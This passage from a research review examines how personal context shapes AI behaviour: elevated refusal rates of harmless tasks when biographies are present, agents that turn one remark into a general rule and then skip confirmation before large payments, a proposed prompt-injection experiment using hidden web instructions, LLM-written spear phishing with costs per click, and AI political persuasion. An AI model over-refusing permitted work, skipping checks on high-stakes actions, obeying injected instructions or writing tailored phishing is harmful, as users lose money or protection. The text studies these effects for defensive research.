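The extra caution also led models to refuse more harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them without a biography, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. The biography alone accounts for more than half of each increase. The additional effect of mentioning the condition was not statistically significant for any model on harmless tasks.

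In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers have overestimated such effects. They tested 16 models with 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability, and found that personas affected refusals less as models became more capable. Their tasks involved classifying text, for example by politeness. The trend may not hold for agents, since Opus 4.5, a very capable model, had the largest increase in Yildirim's study.

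Some extra caution is justified. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators who knew a highly vulnerable user's circumstances rated a model's answers 3 out of 7 for safety, while those who did not rated the same answers 5. Advice on cutting calories, for example, may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Including realistic personal details in the prompt did not fully close the gap, so models do not reliably adapt their answers to what they know about a vulnerable user.

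### Preferences that lead agents to skip safety checks

Personal context can also weaken an agent's checks when the user's request is legitimate. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent saved a note about this. In a new session, the agent was given a task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where asking the user or running a check would have prevented harm.

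Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. In the notes, the agents had often turned a remark about one chore into a general rule, and a model acting as judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. Full transcripts of the original conversations still led to unsafe actions in 10 to 60% of runs, so the wording of the notes isn't the only cause.

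Other notes made models too critical. When memory included a user's complaint about feedback that missed their mistakes, Opus 4.7 invented flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory.

Skipping these checks could weaken a defense against prompt injection. Han and colleagues recommend that an agent ask the user before making a payment the user has not clearly approved, but an agent with a note against asking might make the payment anyway. Liang and colleagues did not test this, as their experiments had no attacker.

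### How to test whether an outsider could exploit this

In all these experiments, the request comes from whoever is using the agent. The experiments show that personal context changes safety behavior, but not that an outsider has exploited it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues come closest, with a scenario in which the user is the attacker and mentions a harmless-looking hobby or project so that a later harmful request will succeed. Someone who took over another person's account might benefit in the same way from the owner's genuine memories.

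With a prompt injection, the model also has to judge whether the user authorized the action. A note about hiking might make a question about fire seem harmless, but it does not show that the user asked the question.

No published experiment appears to have combined the two problems. One way to do so would be to hide a harmful instruction in a web page and vary what the agent remembers about its user:

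| Agent's memory | Attacker's knowledge | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | How well the injection works without personal information |
| Harmless notes on an unrelated subject | None | The effect of having any notes |
| Harmless notes that fit the instruction | None | The effect of a plausible innocent reason |
| The same fitting notes | Has read the notes and adapted the injection | The benefit of knowing the user |

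The instruction should request something the model would refuse even if its own user asked, such as preparing a false insurance claim. Separate tests could use ordinary payments, which are harmful only because the user did not authorize them. In each condition, the injections should be equally well written and the attacker should get the same number of attempts. Researchers should also count refusals of the user's harmless tasks, since Yildirim's results suggest that personal details could reduce successful attacks by making the agent refuse more often. If attacks succeeded more often with fitting notes than with unrelated ones, a user's stored details would help even attackers who had never read them.

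## Phishing emails written from personal information

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. Spear phishing messages are written for one recipient. Attackers used to research each target by hand, so they mostly kept spear phishing for valuable targets, but a language model can now do both the research and the writing. Phishing experiments show what personal information adds when the target is a person instead of a model. Phishing is meant to prompt one quick action, unlike political persuasion, which is meant to change an opinion. Most of the experiments report the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

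### The experiment at a German university

In the largest experiment of this kind, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. They presented the study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

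Their software searched the web for each employee's email address and read the first five results. It found public information about 4,010 people, or 52%. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then used the results to write a profile of each person, picked a fictional sender to suit them, and wrote an email. The researchers read every email and removed four, but did not improve the rest.

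They compared four kinds of email:

- Personalized by models, sent to 3,310 of the people with public information.
- Personalized by a person, sent to another 100 of them. A senior researcher with phishing expertise spent seven minutes on each, using the same kind of search results.
- Generic, written by a model. GPT-4o wrote an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication.
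- Generic, written by a person. This was a password-reset notice adapted from earlier training.

Czybik and colleagues sent the generic emails to everyone without public information and to 600 randomly chosen people with it. The researchers report significance tests but no margins of error, so the 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
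|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9–33.5% |
| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |

The researchers calculated the published 10.0% click rate for emails personalized by models by dividing clicks by the number of emails sent, but they used the number delivered for the other three rates. The table uses the number delivered throughout.

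### "Almost triples" and the factor of 2.4

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that personalization "almost triples" the click rate. This fits the comparison with the generic email that GPT-4o wrote (10.0% against 3.7%, a factor of 2.7). They also report a factor of 2.74, which matches a comparison of all personalized emails, including the 99 that a person wrote, with all generic ones (10.8% against 3.9%).

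*AI Goes Phishing*, the announcement by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives a factor of 2.4, although its subtitle gives a factor of three. BIFOLD doesn't show the calculation, but dividing the 10.0% for the models' personalized emails by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email gives 2.4. The paper uses 2.4 for a different comparison, between the human's personalized emails (24.2%) and the models' (10.0%).

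All of these factors except the last are affected by a difference between the recipients. Everyone who received a personalized email had public information online, but 85% of the people who received a generic one did not. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email, compared with 3.6% of those without. The group without public information may include more unused accounts, since a larger share of the emails sent to it could not be delivered.

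The fairest comparison leaves out people without public information. The researchers split people into three groups by the length of the profile that the software wrote about them. The next table gives the numbers from the paper's appendix, with the two generic emails combined.

| Length of profile | Personalized by models | Generic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 points |
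| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 points |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 points |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 4.5 points |

In this comparison, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.5), an increase of 4.5 percentage points (2.3 to 6.8). Both intervals exclude no effect, but the factor of 1.8 is smaller than either published factor.

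### Why the experiment needed two generic emails

The personalized emails could have drawn more clicks than an old template just because a model wrote them fluently. The researchers therefore also compared them with a GPT-4o email that was fluent but contained nothing about the recipient. It did no better than the template overall (3.7% against 4.1%), so fluent writing alone doesn't explain why the personalized emails did better. This control was demanding because GPT-4o is a stronger model than those that wrote the personalized emails, and the researchers chose the best of its three drafts.

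Among people with public information, the GPT-4o email did somewhat better, at 6.8%. Personalized emails outperformed it by a factor of 1.5, but only 264 people in this group received the GPT-4o email, and the confidence interval (0.96 to 2.4) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The evidence that personalization helps is therefore weaker when personalized emails are compared with this email alone than with both generic emails together.

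The personalized emails also differed from the two controls in subject. Most of the personalized emails were about academic matters such as conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a survey and a password. University staff might click on a conference invitation more often than on a survey, even if everyone gets the same invitation. A third control, with one academic invitation sent to everyone, would have shown how much of the effect came from the subject.

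### More information did not bring more clicks

People with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a personalized email. In that group, personalization added only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models, which tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from their main topics, so the emails contained fewer recognizable details. The evidence for this is modest. The emails reused 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of the words in the others, and an email of fixed length would reuse a smaller share of a longer profile anyway.

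People with long profiles could also differ from those with short ones. They didn't click much less on the generic emails, so they were probably not more careful in general. But well-known academics may receive many dubious conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researcher's own emails got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models' emails, though both were written from the same kind of search results. This suggests that the quality of the writing limits the attack more than the amount of information does. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and in a small trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models did.

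### The cost of a click

The models' work on 4,010 emails cost about $120 (about $100 for computing and $20 for web searches). That is $0.03 per email, or about $0.29 per click at a click rate of 10.4%.

A generic email costs almost nothing to write because the same text goes to everyone. Its cost per click therefore depends on the cost of sending it, which Czybik and colleagues didn't include. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate this cost at about $0.01 per email in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The next table adds that amount to each email and uses the click rates of people with public information. For emails written by a person, it values the seven minutes of work at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use.

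| Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Personalized by models | $0.04 | 10.4% | $0.39 |
| Personalized by a person | $4.04 | 24.2% | $17 |

The generic email is the cheapest way to get a click. Personalization quadruples the cost of an email but doesn't quite double the clicks. A personalized email would be cheaper per click only if sending an email cost more than about $0.04.

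Attackers may still prefer to personalize, because the number of people they can target is limited. If an attacker emails a company's 1,000 employees, generic emails cost $10 in total and get about 59 clicks, while personalized emails cost $40 and get about 104. The additional 45 clicks cost about $0.66 each, which is worthwhile if the attacker earns more than that per click. Under Heiding and colleagues' rough assumptions, an attacker earns between $0.82 and $10.74 per click.

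These calculations leave out the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours of work, or about $16,000. In a single campaign of 4,010 emails, that would add about $4 per email, as much as it costs to have a person write one. Automated personalization is therefore cheap only for attackers who reuse the software or didn't have to build it. Coding agents have probably made such software cheaper to build since then.

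### The 54% click rate in a smaller study

Heiding and colleagues found much higher click rates. They recruited 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, and sent each one of four kinds of email. For two groups, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it. For one of these groups, the researchers could correct the results before sending the email.

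| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

The 42-point difference between the control and the automated emails does not measure the effect of personalization alone, because the emails differed in much more than that. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the first version of the study, describes the control as "arbitrary phishing emails". The researchers took a real spam message that offered a research workshop for a fee and toned it down until email programs accepted it. The automated emails included personal details, but they also had a better offer, were better written and deliberately used persuasion techniques. The control is therefore weaker than either of the generic emails in Braunschweig.

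The human experts' email is a better control. All 24 people in that group received the same text, which offered a place on a research project that spanned many subjects. It used the recipient's name but no other personal details, and it got as many clicks as the emails the software tailored to each person. Using a full profile therefore had no measurable advantage over writing one email that suited the whole group. But with about 25 people per group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

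A formatting mistake also makes this comparison less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert-written emails, the link accidentally covered a large block of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. If the mistake attracted clicks, the click rate would have been below 54% without it.

The participants' explanations suggest that personalization played some part, though people don't always know why they clicked. About 40% of those who received automated emails said that personal relevance made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the control.

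The rates are also much higher than in Braunschweig because the participants were expecting emails. They had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and had given their university and field. The Braunschweig staff had received a warning about phishing.

An earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), shows that click rates can vary widely even when the emails involve no research into individuals. Among 112 participants, the click rate was 19 to 28% for ordinary phishing emails, 30 to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69 to 79% for emails that followed a set of human guidelines for credible and relevant messages. Czybik and colleagues classify all of these as generic phishing.

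*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, also reports many more clicks on personalized emails than on a generic one. A correct name kept the message credible, and a relevant topic made people more likely to click. But the difference in clicks could partly reflect who was in each group. The students who received personalized emails had filled in a form distributed in cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the university's IT department supplied the list for the generic email.

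### Details about coworkers and projects

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails written from details that search results rarely reveal but that resemble what an attacker would find in a mailbox. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job, their duties, the first name of a coworker and a project the two shared. GPT-4o used this information to write eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The participants knew that the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

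| Information given to the model | Would open the link | Convincingness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Also duties | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

The full set of details raised the share who would click by 11 percentage points, and it was the only level that differed from the first by clearly more than chance. Even the simplest email named the workplace, so the study had no email without personal information, and the total effect of personalization could be larger. Participants also knew that every email was fake, so they may not have behaved as they would in their own inbox.

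Among participants who wouldn't open the link, more detail also lowered the share who would report the email from 37% to 28% and raised the share who would just delete it from 14% to 20%. With fewer reports, a company's security team would have less chance to warn others.

Personal details could also give the attack away. In 220 comments, participants said personal relevance made an email more convincing, and in 109 they said it made the email less convincing. One participant became suspicious because the email mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Others found the details too vague. An attacker with accurate information would make fewer of these mistakes.

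### What happens after the click

In Braunschweig, the link opened a page that explained the training, and in Heiding and colleagues' study it opened a survey. Neither study asked anyone for a password, so neither shows how many of the people who clicked would have typed one in. Some would have stopped when asked for a password. In Francia and colleagues' survey, 123 of 161 comments about what an email asked for described the request as a reason for suspicion, and the warning signs included requests for passwords and sensitive documents.

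Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click profits the attacker. They used marketing figures instead, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. If the median applied to phishing, 1,000 personalized emails at the Braunschweig click rate would produce about two victims, and 1,000 generic ones about one.

This also assumes that clicks on crude and personalized emails are equally likely to lead to harm. Someone who clicks on a crude email may be less careful, and so more likely to enter a password. But someone who believes a personalized email may be more likely to trust the page it links to. The advantage of personalization could therefore shrink or grow after the click.

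*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, measured clicks and the actions people completed after clicking in a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails personalized by a model led to more of both than generic emails did. Emails tailored to the organization led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual, possibly because too much personal detail made people suspicious. The generic emails were from earlier campaigns, so other changes over time may explain part of the increase.

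This result is consistent with Heiding and colleagues' finding that a single email written for academics as a group did as well as individually tailored ones. Much of the benefit of tailoring seems to come from knowing what group the recipient belongs to, which an attacker can often learn without private information.

### Warnings, training and filters

A week before the first phishing emails, the Braunschweig staff received training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. About one in ten still clicked on the emails that models had personalized. Czybik and colleagues expect more would have clicked without the warning, and cite an earlier field experiment in which warnings reduced clicks.

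They also expect personalization to have a larger effect among people without warnings or training, but this is less certain. Training often uses generic emails, and the human-written generic email in the experiment closely resembled those in earlier exercises, so staff may have learned to recognize it. Two similar password emails at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% in the experiment. Without training, clicks on generic emails might rise more than clicks on personalized ones, which would lower the ratio of personalized to generic clicks. The experiment had no untrained group, and Czybik and colleagues describe the wider evidence on phishing training as mixed.

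The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. For the experiment itself, they had exempted their server from filtering.

Language models may be better at spotting phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were. It flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails, including every one written by a model, and none of 18 legitimate emails. Eighteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Claude's explanations of why an email was suspicious often cited the sender's address.

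### A compromised assistant as the sender

A compromised assistant could send its user the same kind of deceptive request, with two advantages over a stranger. It could use private mail and past conversations, and the user would already trust it. For example, the Singapore traveler's assistant would know which hotel booking had failed and could ask for the card details again. None of these phishing experiments measured either advantage, because their emails came from outside senders and used public information or details that participants gave in a survey.

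The evidence is mixed on whether more detailed personal information makes phishing emails more effective. Details about coworkers and projects made people somewhat more willing to click in Francia and colleagues' survey, but longer profiles did not help in the Braunschweig study. An assistant's main advantage might be accuracy, since it would be less likely to confuse two people with the same name or mention a duty the user doesn't have. It could also run on a much stronger model than those in the Braunschweig study, and so use the information better.

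The effect of trust could be larger, though the evidence is indirect. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion. In Francia and colleagues' survey, 58 of 62 comments about the channel were negative. One participant would normally look for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking on a link to it. A request from the user's own assistant would come from a familiar source in the usual place, without the suspicious address that helped Claude detect phishing. A user who relies on the assistant to screen mail would also lose that protection. But people might become wary if their assistant suddenly asked for something unusual.

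A study of AI assistants would also measure payment approvals rather than clicks on links. An assistant that can already read mail and make payments may need only the user's approval, not a password. One click on a confirmation button could then complete the payment, whereas a click on a phishing link only opens a page. Researchers could present the same unneeded payment in a message from a stranger and in a request from the participant's own assistant, with and without private details, and count how many people approve it.

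## Political persuasion with and without knowledge of the listener

Political persuasion affects a vote only if it changes what someone thinks and the change lasts until election day. Campaigns try to improve their chances with microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message based on data about the recipient. Microtargeting became notorious through claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in Britain's EU referendum and the American presidential election, both in 2016.

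Microtargeting can help only if people respond differently to the same message. If one argument works best on almost everyone, a campaign can send it to everyone, and data about the recipients adds little. Researchers disagree about how much people's responses differ. Language models have made the question more urgent because they can write a separate message for each voter at almost no cost and can also hold a conversation.

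Some of the first experiments with language models suggested that personal information about the listener makes a model far more persuasive, while others found no effect. A much larger study has since found a small effect.

### Early experiments that found an advantage

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed messages without personalization, according to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites the 2024 paper as support for the idea that language models persuade well because they can tailor messages to each person. It also lists other studies in which people rated personalized messages as more persuasive than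 generic ones, but a high rating does not show that a message changed anyone's mind.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported a similar advantage for political ads tailored to readers' personalities. They warned that AI could become a "manipulation machine" that targets people's individual weaknesses without human help.

The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of persuading the participant than a human opponent without them.

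An 81.2% increase in odds is smaller than it sounds. Two equally good debaters each have 1-to-1 odds of doing better, or a 50% chance. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance.

The 81.2% figure also combines two changes, since it compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was also more persuasive than humans when it had no personal data, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the 81.2% may therefore come from GPT-4's general debating skill.

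Later researchers have often missed this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a "consensus" that personalization is decisive. The paper's experiment cannot test the claim, because the researchers personalized every model's messages.

### Early experiments that found no advantage

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored and untailored political messages written by GPT-4. For some participants, their software inserted the person's details into GPT-4's instructions so that the model could tailor the message. Other participants received messages that GPT-4 wrote without such details. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones had no statistically detectable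 advantage.

Teeny and Matz replied that this did not show that AI cannot personalize effectively. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and suggested that their result might be a lower bound on what such models can do.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial US issues. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Results like these rule out a very large effect, but an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a gain of half a point on a 100-point scale.

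### How the largest study measured opinion change

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had enough participants to detect such a gain. The study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It consists of three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, and analyzes 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Each experiment followed the same steps:

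1. Participants rated their agreement with three statements of a political opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing.
2. Most of them then discussed the issue with a model that had instructions to argue for a particular position. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
3. A control group had no persuasive conversation.
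4. Everyone rated the statements again.

The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group, adjusted for what people thought at the start. To measure the effect of personalization, they compared the final ratings of people who talked to a model that had their personal data with those of people who talked to a model that didn't. The second group is a generic control, which the comparison with human debaters lacks. Both groups talked to the same models, which used the same range of persuasion strategies.

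### Three ways of giving a model personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** The model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
- **In fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is additional training on examples. The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. About half of these came with the participant's rating and explanation and nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how important the issue was to them.
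- **In the choice of reply.** A reward model is a separate model that scores possible replies, in this case by how persuasive they are likely to be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest score. The reward model saw all the personal data in half of the conversations and none of it in the other half.

Conversations without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across all methods and experiments (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), making conversations about 5% more effective. The table shows the 11 comparisons behind this average. "Open" models are ones the researchers trained for conversation themselves, and "developer" models are ones companies had already trained.

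| Experiment | Models | Persuasion training | Effect of personalization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | +0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| 1, first conversation | Developer | None | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | None | +0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2 | Open | None | +0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | +0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
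| 2 | Open | Reward model | +0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Open | Both | +0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| 2 | Developer | None | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| 2 | Developer | Reward model | +0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| 3 | Developer | None | +0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| 3 | Developer | Reward model | +0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

Every estimate is below one point, and only four of the 11 intervals exclude zero. The estimates are highest when a reward model chose the open models' replies, but the intervals overlap too much to show that this method is better than the others.

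The models in this study had much less information about people than an assistant with months of saved conversations would have. Participants could also reveal their views as they talked, even to the models that weren't given personal data. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of having the data in advance, which is probably smaller than the total effect of adapting to a listener.

### Larger gains from training and instructions

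Other changes to the model or its instructions usually made more difference:

| Change | Added effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Reward model, developer models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
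| Reward model, open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training of the model. Their own reward model had its largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. It raised the persuasive effect of a conversation from 5.9 to 9.0 points, an increase of 51%, making Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist with modest resources could therefore gain more from this kind of training than from personal information about each voter.

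The contrast is less clear for models that companies have already trained heavily. The reward model added only 0.63 points to those, and the interval for that estimate overlaps with the one for personal data.

The study also compared eight persuasion strategies. Two of them depend on paying attention to the listener, and both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's own values, lowered the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, lowered it by 1.5 points. The researchers caution that these methods may work better when people use them, since listeners may see an AI as less empathetic.

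### Facts as the mechanism, and their cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the most persuasive models succeed by presenting a lot of information. They measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (0.23 to 0.38). If the claims caused the change, personal data had about the same effect as one or two additional claims.

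Information density is fairly strongly linked to persuasion, accounting for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions and 75% among developer models. But the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organize its argument better, which could explain part of the effect.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the second experiment, the same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%.

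The false claims seem to have been a side effect rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, instead of giving it the ordinary instruction to use facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

They also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive model, training, strategy and use of personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for the average conversation. These conversations would contain an average of 22.5 factual claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The estimate does not show how much of the difference came from personal data, but the separate results suggest that the share was small.

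### An effect that disappeared when researchers removed personalization

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. About 6,500 people in the United States, Canada and Poland had short conversations with models that argued for a candidate or, in Massachusetts, for or against a ballot measure on psychedelics. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved support for a candidate by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

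The researchers examined personalization in two ways. First, they had language models identify 27 persuasion strategies in the transcripts, then used a statistical method to find which ones predicted opinion change. Personalization was among the strongest predictors, along with facts and evidence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), apparently summarizing this work, describes personalization as the most effective strategy.

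A strategy such as personalization can predict opinion change without causing it. Someone who explains their views at length gives the model more to refer to, and may also be more willing to reconsider them. Such conversations would contain more personalization and more opinion change even if personalization had no effect.

The Canadian and Polish experiments tested whether personalization made the model more persuasive by randomly assigning some participants to a model instructed not to personalize. Removing personalization made no significant difference. Removing facts and evidence reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland.

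This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues on what matters most. It does not contradict their finding that personal data helps slightly, since an effect of half a point would probably have been too small to detect with this many participants.

The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People might be more open to a tailored argument if they did not know its purpose, or more suspicious of one that seemed to use too much information about them. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) were more concerned about accuracy, which was worse when chatbots supported right-wing positions.

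### What comparisons with human writers leave out

Many studies test whether AI is more persuasive than people. This is a separate question from whether personalization makes AI more persuasive, though readers often treat the results as evidence about both.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the studies varied widely, and only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization. That estimate covered 300 participants in debates run by Salvi and colleagues. The meta-analysis therefore cannot show whether personal data helps.

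*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found, across 18,978 conversations, that models were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders with strong incentives to win. The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by coaching elite debaters and by limiting the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. A model can write longer messages, and write them faster, than any human opponent, whether or not it knows anything about the listener.

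Research on advertising has the same limitation. Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people ads written for someone high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. When the ads matched the reader's personality, participants chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the human's 48.9%. In a second experiment, 800 people saw ads that relied on general principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, and preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

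The experiments don't show that general persuasion works better than personalization. Both compared AI with human writers, and neither compared a tailored ad with a generic ad by the same writer. The ads also differed between the experiments, because the first used only text and the second added images.

### Donation appeals with generic and mismatched controls

Caffier and colleagues included a generic control and measured donations. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest.

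The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw generic posts, posts written for their own group, and posts written for the opposite group. For example, a religious, right-wing older man saw posts written for a nonreligious, left-wing young woman.

In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. The 2.6-point gain over generic posts was worth about a quarter of a cent.

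It is unclear whether AI produced this gain. The second experiment reused the AI's posts from the first, where personalization had not helped. The human posts were new, and this time the personalized ones came from people writing for others like themselves. Participants rated the persuasiveness of the AI's personalized posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94. The gain might therefore come mainly from the human writers, though the statistical test found no clear difference between human and AI posts.

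The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a gain for one charity could be a loss for another. The experiment shows that personalization can influence a choice between similar options, but it doesn't show that personalization makes people more generous.

### Why the results differ

As in the phishing studies, a weak control can make tailoring look more effective than it is. In the second donation experiment, the AI's mismatched posts scored 4.55 for persuasiveness, so personalized posts would have seemed clearly better if the researchers had left out the generic ones. Timm and colleagues report that an AI debater changed people's positions 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a short text by a human. But the AI had personal data, invented statistics and a full debate in which to use them, and only 33 people took part, so the difference gives little evidence of what the personal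 data contributed.

Timm and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, in which choosing each person's message by a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than sending everyone the best single message. This relative gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single message moved opinions by one point, a 70% improvement would add 0.7 points.

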